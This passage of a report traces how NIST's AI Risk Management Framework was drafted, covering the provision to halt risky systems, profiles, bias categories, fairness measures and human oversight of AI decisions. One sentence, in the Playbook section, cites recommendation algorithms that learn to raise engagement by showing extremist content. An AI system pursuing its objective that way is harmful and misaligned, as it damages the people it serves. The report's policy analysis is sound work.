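|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems | Those with "unacceptable risks" | Some with "the highest risk" | Those with "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
| Signs | None given | Imminent negative impacts, severe harm already occurring, or catastrophic risks | The same, but as examples; imminent impacts must be "significant" |
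| Response | Consider whether to design, develop or deploy the system "at all" | Cease development and deployment "in a safe manner" | Cease development and deployment "in a safe manner" |
| When work can resume | Not stated | When risks can be "sufficiently mitigated" | When risks can be "sufficiently managed" |

Barrett and colleagues had praised the March passage and asked NIST to encourage organizations to avoid systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. The August wording is firmer because it recommends an action. But it treats the halt as temporary, while the March question allowed for never building the system. NIST kept that possibility under the Map function, which leads to a "go/no-go decision."

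NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the online edition of the relevant chapter, has the final wording. "Unacceptable" improves on "highest" in one respect, because even a company whose systems are all harmless has a riskiest one. But the organization usually decides what is acceptable, so a developer with a high tolerance for risk would stop later than a cautious one. "Managed" is also looser than "mitigated", since the responses listed under Manage include transferring a risk to someone else.

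None of the versions gives a probability, so two developers could both put the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand and still disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is "present". An example threshold would have helped. The instruction to stop is in Part 1 of the framework, not in the Core. The nearest entries in the Core are about deciding whether to proceed and being able to deactivate systems that depart from their intended use, but the second would not apply to a dangerous system that works as intended.

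The Berkeley researchers endorsed the August provision and asked NIST to keep it. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) also objected that two entries now covered only "the most significant risks", whereas the March versions had covered all the risks an organization had listed. It noted that reducing several smaller risks may be worthwhile too. NIST revised the entry on measurement so that organizations start with the most significant risks, but the entry on responses still covers only high-priority ones.

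Some of the final text closely follows this second letter. The researchers had warned that "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" might imply that testing could wait until after release, and suggested "The product to be deployed". NIST changed the subject to "The AI system to be deployed". It also adopted, word for word, their suggested opening for a sentence on tracking emergent risks. The letter very probably influenced these passages, though both changes are small.

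The Future of Life Institute's *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023) welcomed the framework as "a global public good". NIST is now revising the framework, and a note above its *Executive Summary* (2023) mentions changes that the White House called for in July 2025. These changes concern references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not the provision on stopping.

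### General-purpose models

In March the Map function referred to a system's "intended purpose", in the singular. Barrett and colleagues argued that this wording suits a narrow tool but not a model such as GPT-3, which people can use for many tasks. If developers consider only one use, they may overlook benefits and dangers and fail to prohibit uses that pose unacceptable risks. NIST kept the singular in August. The researchers repeated their request, and the final version has "intended purposes".

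Commenters also differed on who should manage the risks of these models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to state that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system must meet the requirements for such systems. This is reasonable for risks that arise from the user's application, which the developer may know nothing about. But a hospital that builds a triage assistant on someone else's language model can't easily investigate how the developer trained it. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended a separate AI RMF profile with extra guidance for cutting-edge general-purpose AI.

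NIST said that organizations that build on a pre-trained model should monitor it as part of their regular maintenance, and that suppliers should document the risks that remain for their customers.

### Tiers, profiles and the Playbook

NIST never restored the Implementation Tiers. The closest substitute is a pair of profiles, one describing an organization's current risk management and the other its target. The organization can compare them to find gaps and plan how to close them. NIST suggested that users could also compare their approaches with those of others, but it prescribed no template or common scale, so two companies' profiles may have little in common.

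The August draft also described profiles for particular uses, with hiring and fair housing as possible examples. Avanade doubted these would help much, because even similar organizations differ in their needs and levels of experience, and it asked for a few case studies instead. In the final version, NIST added a third type of profile, for technologies or activities that many sectors share, such as large language models.

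That became the basis for the generative AI profile. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) responded to a draft in May 2024. NIST published the finished profile later that year, about two years after the Berkeley researchers had proposed a profile for general-purpose models. The State Department has also published a profile on AI and human rights, which NIST listed on its website in January 2025. It is for governments and civil society groups as well as companies.

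The Practice Guide became the Playbook, an online collection of suggested actions, references and advice on documentation. NIST released a first draft with the August text, but it covered only Govern and Map, so reviewers had no suggested actions for measuring risks or responding to them. The UC Berkeley researchers expected organizations of various sizes to be able to use the available parts. They proposed adding a question under Map about what harmful behavior a system's objective might encourage, and gave the example of recommendation algorithms that learn to increase engagement by showing people extremist content. By the time NIST published AI RMF 1.0, the Playbook covered all four functions.

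## Bias in context: the third day

In the March draft, NIST dealt with bias in two paragraphs and referred readers to SP 1270 for the rest. The third day of the workshop was largely about that publication. The read-ahead material NIST offered for the day was almost certainly SP 1270, since several panel titles echo its section headings. Five of its six authors had roles at the workshop. Reva Schwartz opened the third day, Lori Perine closed it, and Apostol Vassilev and Kristen Greene each moderated a panel. Patrick Hall had moderated the Govern panel the day before.

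### Three categories of bias

Efforts to fix biased AI concentrate on data and algorithms and overlook the people and institutions around them, according to Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They divided bias in AI into three categories:

- **Systemic bias** comes from institutional practices that favor some social groups over others. It doesn't require prejudice, because people can produce it just by following existing rules.
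- **Statistical and computational bias** is systematic error, often from data that don't represent the population. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, but these don't.
- **Human bias** comes from the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions or fill in missing information. People who know about a shortcut may still be unable to control it.

Schwartz and colleagues did not treat all bias as harmful. An online shop that learns a customer's tastes, for example, is biased in a way the customer may like. They also thought no AI system could be entirely free of the risk of bias.

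### Refusing a loan because of a zip code

Avanade asked NIST to define bias and say whether it meant unfair, unlawful or unintentional bias. Its example was a loan algorithm that rejects people in one zip code more often than people elsewhere with virtually the same finances. All three kinds of bias could contribute to this result.

Systemic bias starts before anyone builds a model. Many American neighborhoods are racially segregated, partly because lenders and landlords once kept Black families out of white neighborhoods. If a bank trains a model on its past lending decisions, the model can learn to repeat them. Removing race from the data doesn't solve this because, as Schwartz and colleagues pointed out, a model can infer race from zip codes. Removing zip codes may not solve it either if other variables carry the same information.

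The statistical part of the bias comes from the bank's limited data. Suppose it has made only 50 loans in the neighborhood and five borrowers defaulted, a rate of 10%. Three more defaults would have raised the rate to 16%, so the estimate is unreliable. The bank also doesn't know whether the people it turned down would have repaid. If it judges each applicant by the neighborhood's average, it commits the ecological fallacy, drawing a conclusion about an individual from data about a group.

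Human bias may enter when a loan officer reviews the refusals. The officer may trust the score because it looks objective, or use it to justify an existing dislike of the neighborhood. Better training data would not change either habit.

Engineers have three main ways to reduce bias in the model itself:

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving more weight to groups with few past loans.
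- In-processing changes the training, for instance by penalizing the model for unequal approval rates.
- Post-processing changes the finished model's output, for instance by using different cutoffs for different groups.

Most of these methods require information about which group each applicant belongs to, and using it can cause legal problems in the United States. Courts distinguish disparate treatment, in which someone is treated less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group. A bank that sets different cutoffs by race to correct a disparate impact may be committing disparate treatment. Lenders are therefore more likely to adjust the model's inputs or settings. They still need to know applicants' race to test the results, and often estimate it from surnames and addresses, although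 addresses can also be a source of the bias.

Schwartz and colleagues added their discussion of the law after public comments on a 2021 draft. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had focused its comments on discrimination in housing and consumer credit.

Avanade considered the zip code problem "a known flaw that needs remediation", but not a risk, at least to the lender. This is right in that the bank in the example has already found the problem. But a bank that hasn't tested its model doesn't know whether it has such a flaw. That uncertainty is a risk to applicants, and to the bank because federal law prohibits discrimination in lending.

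### Health care and datasets

No written account of the third-day panels appears to exist, so SP 1270 and the panelists' suggested readings are the best guide to what the panels covered.

Panel 9 was about how AI bias affects health care. The speakers were Aneesh Chopra of CareJourney, a health data company, and David Vawdrey of Geisinger, a health system. For this panel, NIST listed only articles by the moderator, Miriam Vogel, and a piece on how company boards should oversee AI, with no medical research.

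SP 1270 gives the example of a model that uses patients' past medical costs to predict how much care they will need. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has cost $8,000 and the other $3,000 because the second could rarely get an appointment. The model would rank the second patient as healthier. Schwartz and colleagues noted that this approach severely underestimates the needs of groups with poor access to care, such as African Americans. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model may predict costs accurately and the mistake is to treat cost as a measure of need.

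Panel 10 asked "who and what gets counted" in datasets. Schwartz and colleagues had criticized developers for using whatever data is available and adapting their questions to fit. Data from a social media platform, for example, represent only its users, and often the most active ones. Feedback can make underrepresentation worse. If a voice assistant understands non-native English speakers poorly, they will use it less, and the company will collect fewer recordings of them for the next version.

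The panel's reading list includes *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers develop and use datasets, co-written by the panelist Amandalynne Paullada. Susan Aaronson's suggestions are mostly about international trade in data. The panel probably covered more than representativeness, since a dataset can represent everyone and still include people who never agreed to have their information used this way.

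### Testing in context

The speakers on Panel 11, "Context is everything", were Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Cathy O'Neil of the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA, and Kush Varshney of IBM. The reading list includes IBM's software for measuring fairness and a textbook Narayanan co-wrote, *Fairness and Machine Learning: Limitations and Opportunities*.

One case in SP 1270 shows why testing an algorithm alone may not be enough. Researchers ran a gender-neutral advertisement for careers in science and engineering, and over 20% more men than women saw it. The algorithm was minimizing costs, and advertising to women was more expensive because they make more household purchasing decisions. Someone who read the code would also have needed to know the advertising prices to predict the effect on women.

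Testers also have to choose a measure of fairness. Schwartz and colleagues warned that some measures are incompatible except in special cases, and lending shows why. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for the chance of repayment. It might want two things:

- **Calibration.** In every group, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 repay, and likewise for other scores.
- **Balance.** People who repay have the same average score in every group, and so do people who default.

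Let *a* be the average score of those who repay, *b* the average score of those who default, and *p* the share of a group that repays. The group's average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*:

*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and therefore *p* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

Balance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in every group, so *p* must be the same too. For example, if *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.6, *p* has to be 0.75. If 75% of borrowers repay in one neighborhood and 90% in another, the bank can't satisfy both conditions. The only exception is a model that predicts perfectly, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

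Someone therefore has to decide which condition matters more. Calibration helps a bank set interest rates, but without balance, reliable borrowers in the poorer neighborhood tend to get lower scores than equally reliable borrowers elsewhere.

US employment guidelines use a simpler test. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for one group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that hires 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants would fail, since 45 is 75% of 60. But federal appeals courts disagree about whether plaintiffs must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant.

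A system that passes its tests may also be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Several US cities used an algorithm for coordinating housing for homeless people as a full assessment tool. Its developers, who had designed it for pre-screening, began to phase it out. Schwartz and colleagues thought it was better to reject some systems, such as those based on pseudoscience, than to try to remove their bias.

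### Designing for human values

Kathy Baxter of the software company Salesforce and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington spoke on Panel 12. Friedman helped develop value sensitive design, a method for considering human values throughout a technology's design. It covers both a system's users and the people it affects indirectly, such as the applicant in the loan example, who has more to lose than the loan officer using the system.

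Schwartz and colleagues recommended a related method, human-centered design, which has its own international standard. Designers start by studying the users, their tasks and the setting, then work out requirements, build a prototype, test it with users and repeat the process. For AI, Schwartz and colleagues wanted designers to study the wider society as well as the users' workplace.

Group statistics can hide barriers that disability law addresses. An automated hiring test might give disabled applicants the same average score as everyone else, yet reject a deaf applicant because it relies on audio. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, that applicant may be entitled to an individual accommodation, which adjusting the model to equalize group averages wouldn't provide. A designer who had watched deaf people take the test might have noticed the problem.

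### Whether a human in the loop is a solution

The last panel asked whether a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves an AI system's output, solves the problem. A few days earlier, Fortune had published an article questioning the idea, *Fixing A.I.'s bias problems requires more than a 'human in the loop'* (Vanian, 2022).

Schwartz and colleagues concluded that relying on professionals "to act as a governor on automated processes" is not viable in complex social systems. A doctor or loan officer knows medicine or lending, but usually had no part in building the system and has no training in how to govern it. Such experts may defer to a number because it looks objective, while developers may overestimate how well the experts' own methods have been tested.

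The panelist Ben Green had made a more detailed argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which is on the panel's reading list. Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the human reviewer as the safeguard. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works.

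The panelist Krzysztof Gajos co-wrote two studies on the list, both of which tested how people use AI advice. In one, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Recommendations from a machine learning system did not significantly improve their choices, and wrong recommendations with certain kinds of explanation made their choices worse. The other study tested designs that force people to think, for instance by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most.

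The evidence suggests that organizations should test the person and the system together. A bank, for example, could slip some applications with deliberately wrong scores into a loan officer's queue and count how many the officer catches. The evidence doesn't support removing people from decisions, since an unsupervised system's errors would also go uncorrected.

### From the March draft to AI RMF 1.0

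The March draft put managing bias and fairness in separate classes. NIST connected them in one sentence: "Absence of harmful bias is a necessary condition for fairness." NIST also noted that a system can satisfy every fairness measure and still be harmful simply because it exists. Surveillance technology may be an example, since it can recognize everyone equally well and still be oppressive.

Avanade objected that mitigating bias is something people do, while fairness is the characteristic they want. In August NIST combined the two as "fair, and bias is managed", which partly fits that comment. NIST also added a box on human factors to the framework, raising one of the main doubts from SP 1270, whether a human in the loop can provide the oversight that organizations expect.

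In AI RMF 1.0 the characteristic became "fair – with harmful bias managed". The added word "harmful" follows SP 1270, which had accepted that some bias is harmless or useful. NIST explained that reducing harmful bias doesn't necessarily make a system fair, because a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. NIST never gave Avanade a single definition of bias, but it did say that all three categories can occur without any intent to discriminate. The final section on fairness omits the March remark about systems that are harmful because they exist.

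NIST moved the material on human oversight to an appendix on how people and AI interact, which warns that a person and an AI system together can make more biased decisions than either would alone. Under the Core, organizations define who oversees a system and assess and document that oversight, but they don't have to show that it catches errors. They also evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but they choose the measures themselves, so two banks could use incompatible measures and both follow the framework.

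### The credit-underwriting project

NIST began a separate project to provide more specific help. On August 18, 2022, the same day as the second draft of the framework, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft plan, *Mitigating AI/ML Bias in Context* (Vassilev, Booth and Souppaya, 2022). Vassilev (2022) explained the motive in the presentation *Workshop on Mitigating AI Bias in Context*, saying that just calling for fairness is "too general and leaves the practitioners confused."

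The center released the final plan on November 9. NIST chose credit underwriting, the decision whether to lend to an applicant, as the first case (NIST, 2022). Researchers would build a trial system from commercial and open-source tools and test it with Dioptra, NIST's platform for experiments on machine learning models. Vassilev's slides set out four credit scenarios, including one on people and AI working together, so the project could have tested the human side of the zip code example as well as the model. NIST also planned to study how bias and cybersecurity affect each other.

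The project was supposed to produce a free practice guide, according to NCCoE's *Now Available*. In a later post, NIST said it was still seeking approvals and recruiting partners from finance and technology. NIST does not appear to have published the guide or any results. Finding partners may have been difficult, since a bank that joined would have risked documenting discrimination in its own lending.

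### Diversity provisions and the revision

The March draft had two Govern categories on diversity. In the first, NIST gave priority to "workforce diversity, equity and inclusion processes" and called for a team with varied demographics and disciplines to inform decisions about AI. The second was about taking full account of diversity, accessibility and cultural considerations from people a system might affect. Avanade pointed out that neither subcategory under the second category supported that category's focus on diversity. One was about feedback from outsiders, and the other was about letting teams decide whether to build a system.

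SP 1270 makes a mainly practical case for diverse teams. Schwartz and colleagues cited research in which developers from similar backgrounds made similar mistakes. They also described an exercise at Twitter, which showed that the company's image-filtering AI disfavored people with white hair and memes in non-Latin scripts. But they cautioned that using employees' demographic traits to find problems is not enough and "may not be fair", and recommended also involving users, outside experts and affected communities.

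In AI RMF 1.0, NIST kept the workforce category and added accessibility to its title. It changed the other category to cover engagement with AI actors and dropped the reference to diversity. Under Map, it also asked for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The effect depends on how NIST interprets this. A narrow edit would delete the category's title and the word "demographic", and the framework could still recommend teams with varied expertise and experience. A bank could follow that advice by including someone who knows the neighborhood it keeps rejecting. A broader edit might also change the definition of fairness, which mentions equity, or the category of systemic bias. The instruction doesn't clearly require this,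 since it doesn't mention bias or fairness.

As of December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a revised framework, so the diversity provisions of January 2023 apparently still stand.
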